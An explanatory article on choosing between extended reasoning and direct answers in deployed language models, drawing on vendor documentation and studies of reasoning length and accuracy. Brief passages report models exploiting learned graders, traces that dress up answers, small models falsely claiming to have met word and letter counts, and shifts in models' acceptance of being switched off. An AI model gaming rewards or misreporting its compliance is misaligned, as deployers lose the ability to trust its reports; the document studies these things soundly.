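# When a deployed AI model should use extended reasoning, and when it should answer directly

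## What extended reasoning is and what the choice involves

A large language model writes its output one token (a short word or part of one) at a time. Until late 2024, models usually began their answer with the first token. Since then, developers have trained models to write out their working before answering. This process is called extended reasoning, though vendors also call it "thinking", and the text it produces is called a reasoning trace. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the machine-learning writer Raschka defines a reasoning model as one that produces this intermediate text, and warns readers not to assume that such a model literally reasons as people do. By his account, most current language models are reasoning models in this sense.

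A short question shows the difference. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide for developers, lists this one among its hard tasks: find the sum of all whole-number bases *b* above 9 for which the number written 17 in base *b* divides the number written 97 in base *b*. A model that answers directly writes "70", or some other number, and stops. Whatever arithmetic it does has to happen inside the network before the first digit appears. With extended reasoning, the same model might first write something like this:

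> In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Subtracting nine times the first from the second gives 9b + 7 − 9(b + 7) = −56, so b + 7 must divide 56. The divisors of 56 are 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 14, 28 and 56. Since b is over 9, b + 7 is over 16. That leaves 28 and 56, so b is 21 or 49. Both work, since 196 / 28 = 7 and 448 / 56 = 8. Their sum is 21 + 49 = 70.

A model using extended reasoning writes out a reasoning trace before it gives the answer. Each line becomes input for the next, so the model can build on intermediate results and sometimes catch a mistake. Google's example of an easy task is "Where was DeepMind founded?", which leaves very little to work out in a trace.

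Traces take time and cost money. According to OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models, they can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI hides the raw text but bills it at the output rate. A trace can also lead a model to a wrong answer when it would have answered correctly without one. Someone or something therefore has to decide, for each request, whether the model should reason and how much, a choice called mode selection.

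### How training produces long traces

The Chinese lab DeepSeek published the best-known recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a base model and gave it problems in mathematics, code and logic whose answers a program could check. For each question the model wrote 16 responses. A correct final answer earned a reward, as did putting the working in its marked place, and nobody graded the working itself. The training program then compared each response with the others in its group:

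$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response *i*, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that response. If 4 of the 16 responses are right and we ignore the formatting reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response then gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the whole text of the right responses more likely, including the reasoning trace.

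This rule doesn't require long responses, but responses grew steadily longer during training. On hard problems, those that checked a step or tried a second approach seem to have reached the right answer more often, and those habits spread. Over the same period, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Those scores are now dated, but the basic method is still used, and developers have since added techniques such as length penalties to teach one model several levels of effort.

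The same rule explains why a trace can be useless. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the reward for a final answer as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\}$$

which is 1 if the checker accepts answer *y* to question *x*, and 0 otherwise. The trace does not appear in the formula. A correct response earns the full reward if its trace found the answer, and it earns exactly as much if the trace wandered for a page or dressed up an answer that the model would have given anyway. Models trained this way can learn to lean on memorised patterns and surface cues, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a study of small models on mathematics. Another paper puts its conclusion in its title, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). Part of its method is to hand a question and a trace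 to a second model and have that model predict the answer, which is one way to find out whether the text leads where it appears to lead.

Developers can reward individual steps instead. These process rewards give denser feedback, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes them as harder to collect and easier to game when the scoring is slightly off. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* adds that they can also produce overlong chains. DeepSeek avoided learned graders for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them, and it conceded that R1 still overthought simple questions. A model's long traces are therefore decent evidence that long traces helped on average on its training problems, but much weaker evidence that a particular trace helps with a particular customer's request.

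### Switches, effort levels and budgets

Vendors offer three kinds of control over reasoning, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

An on/off switch runs the same model with or without a reasoning trace. Raschka explains that when thinking is switched off in the open model Qwen3, the software inserts an empty reasoning section at the start of the reply, so the model goes straight to the answer. Off switches are becoming rare among the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return an error when a developer tries to disable thinking, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the setting "none". According to OpenAI's model documentation, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra still accepts it. Google's lowest setting for several Gemini 3 models, "minimal", results in almost no thinking on most queries but doesn't guarantee that thinking is off.

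An effort level is a named setting such as low, medium or high. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, a Claude model still reasons about a sufficiently difficult problem, but less than at high effort. Lower effort also means fewer and terser tool calls, which matters for an agent, a model that works in many steps by calling tools and reading their results. Anthropic warns that the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and it tells developers to run a fresh comparison rather than copy their old setting.

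A thinking budget is a number that sets how much a model reasons. On Google's Gemini 2.5 models, a developer can set a target for thinking tokens, though Google cautions that a model may overshoot or undershoot it. On some of these models, 0 turns thinking off and −1 leaves the amount to the model. The firm limit in most interfaces is the cap on total output, which covers both the reasoning trace and the answer. If the trace uses up the whole cap, the deployer (the organisation that built the model into its product) pays for the reasoning but receives no visible answer. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when first trying its reasoning models. A test that sets the cap too low can score a model as wrong when it only ran out of tokens.

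### Who makes the choice

Often a person chooses the effort level. A developer sets it in each request to the model, and a user of the Claude app picks it from a menu beside the send button.

Many people never touch the menu, so they get the product's default. Most Claude models start at high effort, but Opus 5.5 starts at medium, so a developer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without specifying a level drops one level. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, administrators on Enterprise plans can set the level at which every new chat begins and remove levels from the menu.

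A router is a separate component that makes the choice. It reads each request and sends it to either a fast or a reasoning model or mode, as ChatGPT's Auto setting did for GPT-5.

The last option is to let the model choose, a design called adaptive thinking. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes how this works in Claude. Claude may answer a simple factual question without a reasoning trace, but it produces a long one for a multistep proof. No effort level guarantees a trace on every request. OpenAI and Google say their current models adjust similarly.

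In practice, these arrangements are combined. For example, a company sets medium effort as the default, an employee raises it to high for one chat, and the model still skips the trace on a greeting. Each decision is based on different information. The deployer can know how much a mistake would harm its business, but it usually fixes the setting before any request arrives. A router or an adaptive model chooses based on the request, but has no information about how the answer will be used unless somebody has put that in the prompt. Mode selection is hard in large part because a good choice depends on both the request and the consequences of a mistake, and this information is usually split between them.

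### The decision rule

Compare one type of request under less reasoning and under more. A helped case is a request that comes out wrong with less and right with more. A hurt case is the reverse. More reasoning is worth using when

$$P(\text{helped}) \times V \;>\; P(\text{hurt}) \times C + T$$

where *V* is the value of a corrected error, *C* the cost of a new error, and *T* the cost of the extra tokens and delay on each request, all in the same unit. "Less" and "more" can be thinking off and on, or low and high effort. A model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can be helped on one run and not on the next. The probabilities are therefore rates over many requests of one type.

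Suppose that reasoning helps 3% of requests and hurts 2%. Over 1,000 requests, it corrects 30 errors and introduces 20, so accuracy rises by one percentage point. Now suppose that each error it introduces does five times as much harm as each error it corrects. If a corrected error counts as one unit, the gain is 30 units and the loss is 100, which leaves the deployer 70 units worse off even before the cost of the extra tokens. At these rates, the benefit disappears once an introduced error does one and a half times as much harm as a corrected one.

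An accuracy score counts all wrong answers equally, but the two modes may fail in different ways, and some failures are more harmful than others. For example, a support tool that answers directly might tend to fail by saying it cannot find an order, after which the customer asks again. With extended reasoning, it might fail less often, but do so by making a well-argued promise of a refund that company policy does not allow.

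The asymmetry can also favour reasoning. Suppose a tool sorts incoming messages by urgency, and reasoning corrects its errors on 2% of them but introduces new errors on 3%. Accuracy falls by one percentage point. But suppose the corrected errors are missed emergencies, and the new ones are false alarms that do a fifth as much harm. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, reasoning prevents 100 units per 1,000 messages and adds 30. A deployer who looked only at accuracy would turn reasoning off and leave 20 emergencies in the wrong queue.

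*T* matters most for low-stakes, high-volume requests. If reasoning never hurts, corrects an error in 3% of requests and costs two cents each time, it pays off only if a corrected error is worth more than about 67 cents. *T* also includes delay, which can easily outweigh the cost of the tokens on a voice call.

### Hard requests and helped requests

Every request that both modes have answered falls into one of four cells. With made-up counts that fit the first example:

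| Per 1,000 requests | Right with more reasoning | Wrong with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with less reasoning** | 850 (right in both) | 20 (hurt) |
| **Wrong with less reasoning** | 30 (helped) | 100 (wrong in both) |

Accuracy is 87% with less reasoning and 88% with more. Over 1,000 requests, this difference could mean that more reasoning corrected 10 answers and made none wrong, or that it corrected 130 and made 120 wrong. If a new error is five times as bad as an old one, the first case is a gain of 10 units and the second a loss of 470. To tell them apart, a deployer has to run both modes on the same requests and compare the results for each request.

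The table also separates two properties that are easy to run together. A request is difficult, for a given model, if the model tends to get it wrong. It benefits from reasoning if the model gets it wrong with less and right with more. Everything in the bottom row is difficult for the model when it reasons less, but only the left-hand cell of that row benefits. Consider two invented workloads, one asking for obscure facts and one asking for the totals of short invoices:

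| Per 1,000 requests | Obscure facts | Invoice totals |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both | 390 | 940 |
| Wrong in both | 600 | 5 |
| Helped | 5 | 50 |
| Hurt | 5 | 5 |

The model gets 39.5% of the obscure facts right in either mode, because more reasoning can't produce a fact it never learned, though a search tool might find it. The invoices are much easier. The model gets 94.5% of them right with less reasoning and 99% with more, because it makes fewer mistakes when it writes out the sums.

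Vendors mostly advise choosing by task difficulty. Google suggests that thinking could be off for easy tasks and at its maximum for hard ones, and Anthropic recommends raising the effort level for complex work. This is a sensible first guess, since the contest problem about number bases is hard and is also the kind of problem that written working helps with. But difficulty is a poor guide for workloads like the two above. A deployer who used reasoning only for the harder one would pay for 1,000 traces with no net gain in accuracy. On the invoices, the deployer would avoid 5 new mistakes but leave 50 wrong totals that reasoning would have corrected.

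## Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Because a model's output is partly random, some of the questions it gets wrong with reasoning but right without it are due to chance. Chance alone would produce about as many questions with the opposite result. To show that reasoning itself lowers accuracy, researchers need a type of task on which accuracy falls as the reasoning trace gets longer.

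*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents several tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses when it answers, and inverse scaling means that accuracy falls as that computation increases. The researchers, many of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open models DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ 32B. Developers have since replaced these models, so their scores should not be read as estimates for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The tasks still show how longer reasoning can lead to a worse answer.

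### An apple and an orange

The simplest task asks a model to count two things. The prompt opens with a line such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends with "Calculate how many fruits you have". The right answer is always 2. Between the two lines, the researchers inserted one to five distractors. In one version these were probabilities and other puzzle-like numbers, and in another they were snippets of Python code. Each version had 2,500 questions. Here is an invented prompt on the same pattern:

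> You have an apple and an orange. There is a 37% chance that the apple is a Gala, and twice that chance that the orange came from Spain. Calculate how many fruits you have.

With little or no reasoning, all nine models got nearly all of the number-laden questions right. A long trace that goes wrong might run like this:

> The question gives two probabilities, so the answer may be an expected value. The chance of a Gala is 0.37 and the chance of a Spanish orange is 0.74. Or it could just be 2, since there is one apple and one orange. But then the percentages would have no purpose. 0.37 + 0.74 = 1.11, so the expected number of fruits is 1.11.

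In real reasoning traces, Gema and colleagues found that models considered the irrelevant details, reached the simple answer, and then returned to the details. The models tried to use everything in the prompt. This works well on a school exam, where most of the numbers are needed, but poorly in a product that adds loosely related documents to every request.

With longer reasoning, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% when the distractors were numbers, and to about 80% when they were code. When the researchers set the effort level of OpenAI's o3, its accuracy stayed stable with longer reasoning on the number distractors and rose on the code distractors, though from a lower starting point.

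o3 had a different weakness. The researchers wrote 812 more questions that looked like famous puzzles but had trivial answers. One states the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the well-known birthday paradox, and then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Opus 4 and R1 often began by naming the paradox and then applied the mathematics that belongs to it. o3 did poorly too, and it did better when the prompt contained *more* distractors. The likely reason is that the extra text hid the resemblance to the famous puzzle.

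### Two ways to get a longer trace

The study counted a trend as inverse only if accuracy fell by more than two percentage points and the confidence intervals did not overlap. It varied the length of the reasoning trace in two ways, one of which provides stronger evidence than the other.

In the controlled setup, the researchers asked for a given amount of reasoning. For Claude and the open models, the prompt combined a phrase, ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", with a number of tokens, such as 1,024 or 4,096. For OpenAI's models, they set the effort to low, medium or high. They also tested Claude and the open models with thinking turned off, which OpenAI's models didn't allow.

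In the natural setup, the researchers let the model decide how long to reason. They collected five responses to each question, sorted them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank across all the questions. Every question appears once at every rank, so the longest responses don't come disproportionately from hard questions. But because the model chose the length, an early mistake may have made a response longer, rather than the extra length causing the mistake.

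Opus 4's counting errors appeared in both setups, which makes them the firmest result in the study. With five distractors, R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest. This was R1's most dramatic result, but it did not appear when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

The logic puzzle results call for the same caution. The models solved 200 "zebra puzzles", in which a solver uses a list of clues to work out, for example, which person has which job and lives in which house. In the natural setup, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer for Opus 4, o3 and R1, most steeply for R1. In the shortest traces, the models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they tried every arrangement and reopened sound deductions. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, R1 still got worse as the budget grew, but o3's changes were mostly noise. Opus 4 improved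 with moderate reasoning, then declined, then recovered. A deployer who read only the natural results and turned thinking off for scheduling problems could lose Opus 4's initial improvement.

### Plausible but wrong clues

The study also gave the models a task closer to office work: predicting students' grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress. In the real data, study time is by far the best predictor of grades, with a correlation of 0.73. When Opus 4 answered directly, its predictions mostly followed study time. As it was asked to reason for longer, it relied more on sleep and stress, which seem plausible but predict little, and its errors grew.

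This result was less consistent across models than the counting one. In the controlled setup, errors also grew for Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini, but Qwen3-32B improved and several models showed no clear trend. Adding 8 or 16 other students and their actual grades to the prompt improved predictions and largely removed the drift towards sleep and stress, with thinking still on.

On four standard sets of arithmetic word problems, the models stayed accurate with extended reasoning. One of these sets, GSM-IC, adds irrelevant sentences to school problems, so a stray fact is not enough to make longer reasoning less accurate. A deployer who checks a model's published mathematics scores would therefore see no sign of the problem. Gema and colleagues wrote most of their questions to provoke these failures, and they acknowledge that synthetic tasks may misrepresent what happens in real use. Their study shows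 that longer reasoning can cause errors, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

Reasoning length also changed answers to some questions that have no correct answer. When asked whether it minded being switched off, Sonnet 4 gave the accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot, while o3 went from 72% to 76%. The result of a safety check at one reasoning length may not hold at another.

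### Why long traces and wrong answers go together

Anyone with a log of a model's traces can plot length against errors, and the plot will usually show more errors among the long ones. The trouble is that harder questions draw longer traces and also produce more wrong answers. Consider an invented workload, half easy and half hard:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical trace with thinking on | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
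| Right with thinking on | 95% | 40% |
| Right with thinking off | 90% | 20% |

Thinking improves accuracy on both the easy and the hard questions in the log, and it helps most on the hard ones, where the traces are longest. Even so, 60% of the long traces end in a wrong answer, against 5% of the short ones. A deployer who turned thinking off for hard questions because of that gap would halve the accuracy on them.

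In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), a test of translating logic into a form that a computer can check, Claude Opus 4.6's typical reasoning trace was four to six times as long on items it failed as on items it passed. The paper reasonably takes this as a sign that a bigger reasoning budget would not help the model pass the hard items, but the difference in length is not evidence that a smaller budget would help.

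*Thinking in Structures* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced SSI-Bench, a set of 1,000 questions about photographs of roofs, bridges, towers and similar structures. For each question, a model must rank parts of the structure, for instance by height above the ground. When the researchers grouped the questions by how many thinking tokens a model had used, accuracy was highest at moderate use and lower with less or more. Because each group contains different questions, this pattern does not show that capping the trace at a moderate length would improve accuracy. The study also includes an experiment that corrects the misleading plot of these results.

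The researchers also ran Gemini 3 Pro on the whole set at two thinking levels. It got 27.1% right at the low level and 29.5% at the high level, while people scored 91.6%. Some of the 2.4-point gain may be luck, and the high level did worse on some of the questions that require matching two photographs or estimating volumes. But more reasoning slightly improved overall accuracy, even though the plot for the same benchmark seemed to show that long reasoning hurt.

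Comparing different attempts at the same question removes some of the problem. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, did this with several open models on a set of visual puzzles and found that failed attempts still had longer traces than successful ones on the same puzzle. By contrast, people who solved a puzzle had usually spent longer on it than those who failed. However, each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between models, and a puzzle can be hard for one model and easy for another. On a set of relational reasoning problems, where each model made only five to eight errors, a separate analysis of the models found longer traces on the successful attempts.

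The better evidence comes from experiments in which the researcher sets the reasoning mode or budget and keeps the questions the same. Switching modes may still change more than the reasoning trace. For example, some vendors recommend different sampling settings for each mode. This makes it harder to tell whether length itself lowers accuracy, but it matters much less to a deployer, who can only use the modes the vendor provides.

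### The same questions with thinking on and off

Such comparisons on models from 2026 have had mixed results, sometimes within one model. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on six small tasks about the characters in a text, such as counting them or finding the longest of several strings. These tasks are harder for a language model than they look, because one token often covers several letters.

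The clearest harm was in Qwen3.6-27B, on the task of deciding whether a string is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions:

| Solved examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

With four examples, the model correctly identified nearly every non-palindrome whether thinking was on or off. But it recognised only 77% of true palindromes with thinking on, compared with 91% with it off. The published figures imply that, among 800 strings, thinking made 55 correct answers wrong and 2 wrong answers right, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

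Without examples, though, thinking scored 3.6 points higher. The examples showed questions with finished answers, so they may have reversed the result by leading the model to cut its working short, but the study did not test this. For the same model and task, the better mode depended on whether the prompt included examples. A deployer who compares modes on a prompt without examples and then ships one with them may pick the wrong setting.

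Thinking also did harm mainly on this one task. With four examples, the two modes scored within about three points of each other on the other five tasks. Thinking raised the score on counting characters from 98% to 100%.

Gemma4-31B's nearly identical scores with thinking on and off are poor evidence that reasoning made no difference. Larni and colleagues describe thinking as having no effect on the four easier tasks, but their cost record lists zero thinking tokens for the model's thinking-on runs with four examples, and the two modes' reported scores are identical on four of the six tasks. Either thinking never ran or the software failed to log it.

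Models built to reason on every request did well on several of these tasks. DeepSeek-R1-32B found the longest string 99.8% of the time and correctly answered 99.4% of questions about whether a string contains a given letter. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored 89% at counting the edits that turn one string into another, while no other model got above 43%. Neither model was tested with thinking truly off. DeepSeek's "non-thinking" configuration only stopped the software from accounting for the trace. These scores therefore can't show that reasoning was responsible, but they are evidence against any rule that long traces lower accuracy on spelling-type tasks.

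Social judgments split in another way. Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, took 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The models saw the post and one reply, and had to predict the poster's reaction: the emotion, belief or intent in the next message. In a separate task they saw two replies and had to pick the one that had changed the poster's mind. Three sizes of Qwen3.5 took the test in both modes. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when thinking was on:

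| Model | Emotion | Belief | Intent | More persuasive reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −0.25 | −2.5 | −0.25 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +5.5 | −2.0 | −7.25 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +7.75 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −3.0 |

Most of these changes are too small to rely on. The last column covers 200 discussions, so a change of three points is six discussions. The gains on emotion in the two larger models are more substantial. Zamani and colleagues suggest that emotion is often implicit, so the model has to infer it, while people tend to state their beliefs openly. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it.

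The 35B model also shows how an average can hide a large loss on one task. Its average accuracy across emotion, belief and intent fell by only 1.25 points, but that figure combines a clear gain on emotion with a loss of more than seven points on intent. The loss on intent would matter a great deal to a company that used the model to guess whether an unhappy customer was about to cancel.

### Counting over a long conversation

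Several of the failures so far involve counting, but in another counting experiment the direct answers failed instead. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models a series of letters, one per conversational turn, and then asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. A typical trial had 40 letters, such as 22 As and 18 Bs. At the last letter, the researchers split each conversation into two identical copies, and the model answered directly in one and after thinking in the other.

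To see which letters had influenced the answer, they fitted this equation to the results:

$$y = b + \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i x_i + \varepsilon$$

*y* is how strongly the model's final scores favour A over B, and $x_i$ is +1 if letter *i* was A, −1 if it was B and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ measures how much the letter at position *i* affected the answer, *b* is any constant bias towards one letter, and ε is noise. A model that counts the letters would give every position the same weight.

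When the models answered directly, the last few letters had a large influence on the answer, the first had a little, and those in the middle had hardly any. If the 18 Bs came late, the model tended to answer B. On average, the models gave the right answer a probability of about 50%. With thinking on, performance improved and the letters had nearly equal influence. In the inspected traces, the models usually went back through the letters and wrote out a tally, which they could then use for the final answer.

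Adding irrelevant letters did not lower accuracy here, unlike adding distractors in the apple-and-orange task. A plausible reason is that models may try to use an irrelevant percentage in a calculation, which they can't do with a stray letter.

Reasoning traces grew with the number of letters, so counting takes more computation in longer conversations. All seven models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters active at a time, and larger ones may count better without a trace. Models can also miscount when they reason. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces that ended in a wrong count. In some, the model used a valid shortcut, such as adding one to the number of commas in a list, but guessed the number of commas.

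### Recalling stored facts

Reasoning surprisingly often helps a model recall a fact it has learned, even when the question is simple and there is nothing to work out. Answering such questions directly would save tokens but could lower accuracy. The obscure facts in the previous section were different, because they were mostly ones the model had never learned.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they knew them. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it, without thinking, when shown the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which reversed the direction. For example, a model might correctly answer where Oasis played its first gig but not which band first played at that venue.

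Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about 26% to 34% of them without thinking, and 11% or 12% with thinking. Among models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but could not be recalled in a direct answer. It recovered only 5% to 20% of those that did not appear to be stored. The gains were largest for little-known facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20 points on facts from rarely visited pages and by 11 points on facts from popular ones.

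A reasoning trace can help even on questions that need no intermediate steps. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the length of the original trace. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less. The extra tokens evidently let the network do more computation, even when they have no content.

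Because the filler never changes, this setup can also isolate the effect of length. On the first set of questions, results improved as the filler grew to about 2,048 tokens, then got steadily worse at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Length itself caused the decline, since there were no distractors and the conditions did not differ in difficulty.

But filler never helped as much as real reasoning, so the content matters too. Reasoning traces on these questions tend to list related facts. When the researchers extracted those facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off, it regained most of the benefit of reasoning. This suggests that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer.

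The mechanism can also mislead the model, because it generates those related facts itself and some are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the facts in each trace, and found that traces containing an invented fact were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could by default, and that further training can improve their recall. When thinking helps little on factual questions, the cause may therefore be how the model learned to reason rather than a lack of stored knowledge.

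## Following instructions with thinking on and off

A model can get the content of an answer right and still break a rule about its form. A company might want a product description of at least 300 words, a notice that ends with a fixed sentence, or a reply entirely in French. A program can check many such constraints, so researchers can count how often a model obeys them with thinking on and off.

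IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following, has 541 prompts. Each is a short writing task with one or more constraints, drawn from 25 types, and an answer passes only if it satisfies every constraint in its prompt. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval with thinking on and off on five sizes of the open model Qwen3 and four of Tencent's Hunyuan. Each model had the same weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the same prompts in both modes. The reasoning trace was removed before scoring, so only the final answer counted.

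### Small averages, many changed results

| Model | Passed, thinking off | Passed, thinking on | Helped | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 73.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.1% | 49.7% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
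| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4% | 63.4% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | 10.4% | 8.5% |

Thinking lowered every Qwen3 score, by between 0.55 and 3.52 percentage points. Three of the four Hunyuan models scored higher with thinking on, and the fourth stayed level. Thinking changed the result on 10% to 20% of prompts in Qwen3 and 19% to 24% in Hunyuan, many more than these averages suggest. Qwen3-14B, for example, followed the instructions in 26 prompts only with thinking on and in 29 only with thinking off.

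None of the five Qwen3 losses is large enough by itself to rule out chance. All five are in the same direction, but they come from related models tested on the same prompts, so they are not independent. Chance will also explain some of the prompts whose results changed between modes, since a small difference in the input can change a borderline answer. The study did not measure how often this happens when the mode stays the same. To show that thinking does more than change results at random, the evidence must include a pattern to which constraints improve and which get worse.

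### Planning and exact form

Senthil Kumar compared 25 types of constraint and found that thinking mostly improved compliance with five of them. These include reaching a total number of words, limiting how often a letter appears, and starting a particular paragraph with a given word. The study calls these planning constraints because the model has to keep track of something across the whole answer. For example, one prompt asks for two poems about the joy of having dyed hair, with at least 300 words in all.

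Compliance got worse for nine types of instruction, including using no commas, writing only in lower case, ending with an exact phrase, and repeating the request word for word. A single stray character can break such a rule. The study calls these precision constraints, though "exact-form constraints" is a plainer name. Compliance with the other 11 types changed in no consistent direction.

Across the Qwen3 models, thinking raised the pass rate on planning constraints by 5.3 points and lowered it on exact-form constraints by 8.5 points. The grouping partly guarantees this result, because Senthil Kumar looked at the Qwen3 scores first and put the constraint types that thinking consistently hurt into the exact-form group. The Hunyuan models are a better test because he kept the same groups for them. With thinking on, all four improved on planning constraints, by 10.6 to 20.1 points, and got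 worse on exact-form ones, by 5.3 to 9.6 points. The split is therefore probably not specific to one model family, although two families and one benchmark are limited evidence for a general rule.

The group names are less reliable than the numbers. Writing a set number of bullet points sounds like planning, and producing valid JSON (a strict data format) sounds like exact form, yet both were among the 11 types that thinking neither consistently helped nor consistently hurt. A deployer can't reliably tell from the wording of a new rule whether thinking will help a model follow it. Even within the planning group, thinking fixed 73 constraints but broke 39 across the five Qwen3 models.

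### Possible causes of the exact-form loss

A longer answer has more chances to break an exact-form rule, such as a ban on commas. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the exact-form loss with thinking on shrank from 8.5 points to about 2, while planning constraints still gained about 4. The median length changed by between −9 and +16 words, but the average rose by 11 to 67, so a minority of answers must have become much longer. Matching by length excludes those answers, along with many others, and can't show that their length caused the failures. An answer may be long because the model has already lost track of its instructions. A deployer who sees exact-form errors rise with thinking on should still read the unusually long answers first.

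A model can also discuss a rule in its trace and then break it in the answer. The study used a small search model to score how closely each part of a trace matched the constraint. For planning constraints, the best score in a trace had almost no correlation with whether the answer passed (about 0.02). For exact-form constraints, the correlation was −0.05 with this method but +0.21 with a second scoring method, so it remains unclear whether the two are related.

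A model can plan for a required word or letter count, miss it, and still report that it complied. Qwen3-1.7B planned its hair-dye poems at 150 words each and ended its answer with "Word count: 300", but it had written 247 words. Qwen3-4B had to write a scoring guide for an employee named Clarissa using the letter *i* fewer than six times. In its trace, it spelled out the headings letter by letter but largely ignored the text that would go under them. Its answer ended by giving the total as 5, but the actual total was 69. A model can count the letters in its answer while thinking only if it drafts the full answer in the trace, and its own statement that it has complied is very weak evidence that it has.

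Senthil Kumar also tried to locate the failures inside the network, using activation patching. As a model reads a prompt, each layer of the network produces a large set of numbers. Senthil Kumar saved these numbers from the mode that had obeyed a constraint, copied them into the mode that had broken it, one component of one layer at a time, and let the model answer again. On average, the new answer obeyed exact-form constraints in about 32% to 58% of attempts, depending on the model's size, and planning constraints in 14% to 40%. Senthil Kumar cautiously interprets this to mean that the information needed for exact form is often already present when the model finishes reading the prompt, while some planning gains depend on work done in the trace.

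The study's prompt templates cast doubt on this reading. Both modes receive identical text until the thinking-off version adds an empty reasoning section at the end. Qwen3 processes text from left to right, so this addition can't affect the numbers for anything before it. The copied numbers should therefore have matched the ones they replaced, apart from rounding. The success rate also barely depended on which kind of component the study copied, as one would expect if copying did almost nothing. More likely, many failures were near-ties that disappeared when the model ran again with tiny numerical differences. If so, the experiment shows that many of the changed results were fragile, especially on exact-form rules, but provides little evidence about how thinking causes harm.

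### Larger losses in a study of prompted reasoning

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had reported much larger losses on IFEval. Scores fell for 13 of 14 models when a prompt told them to think step by step, and Llama-3-8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%. But most of these models had no built-in thinking, so they wrote their reasoning as ordinary text under one heading and their answer under another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which does have a built-in mode, scored 90.6% with it off and 90.2% with it on.

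The study also compared DeepSeek-V3 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 1.9 points lower. The two models also differ in training, so the gap may not be due to thinking. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) switched thinking on and off in 11 models to test whether thinking damaged a conversational trait called "warm restraint". It found no significant harm in any of them. Large losses appeared only in comparisons between separately trained models.

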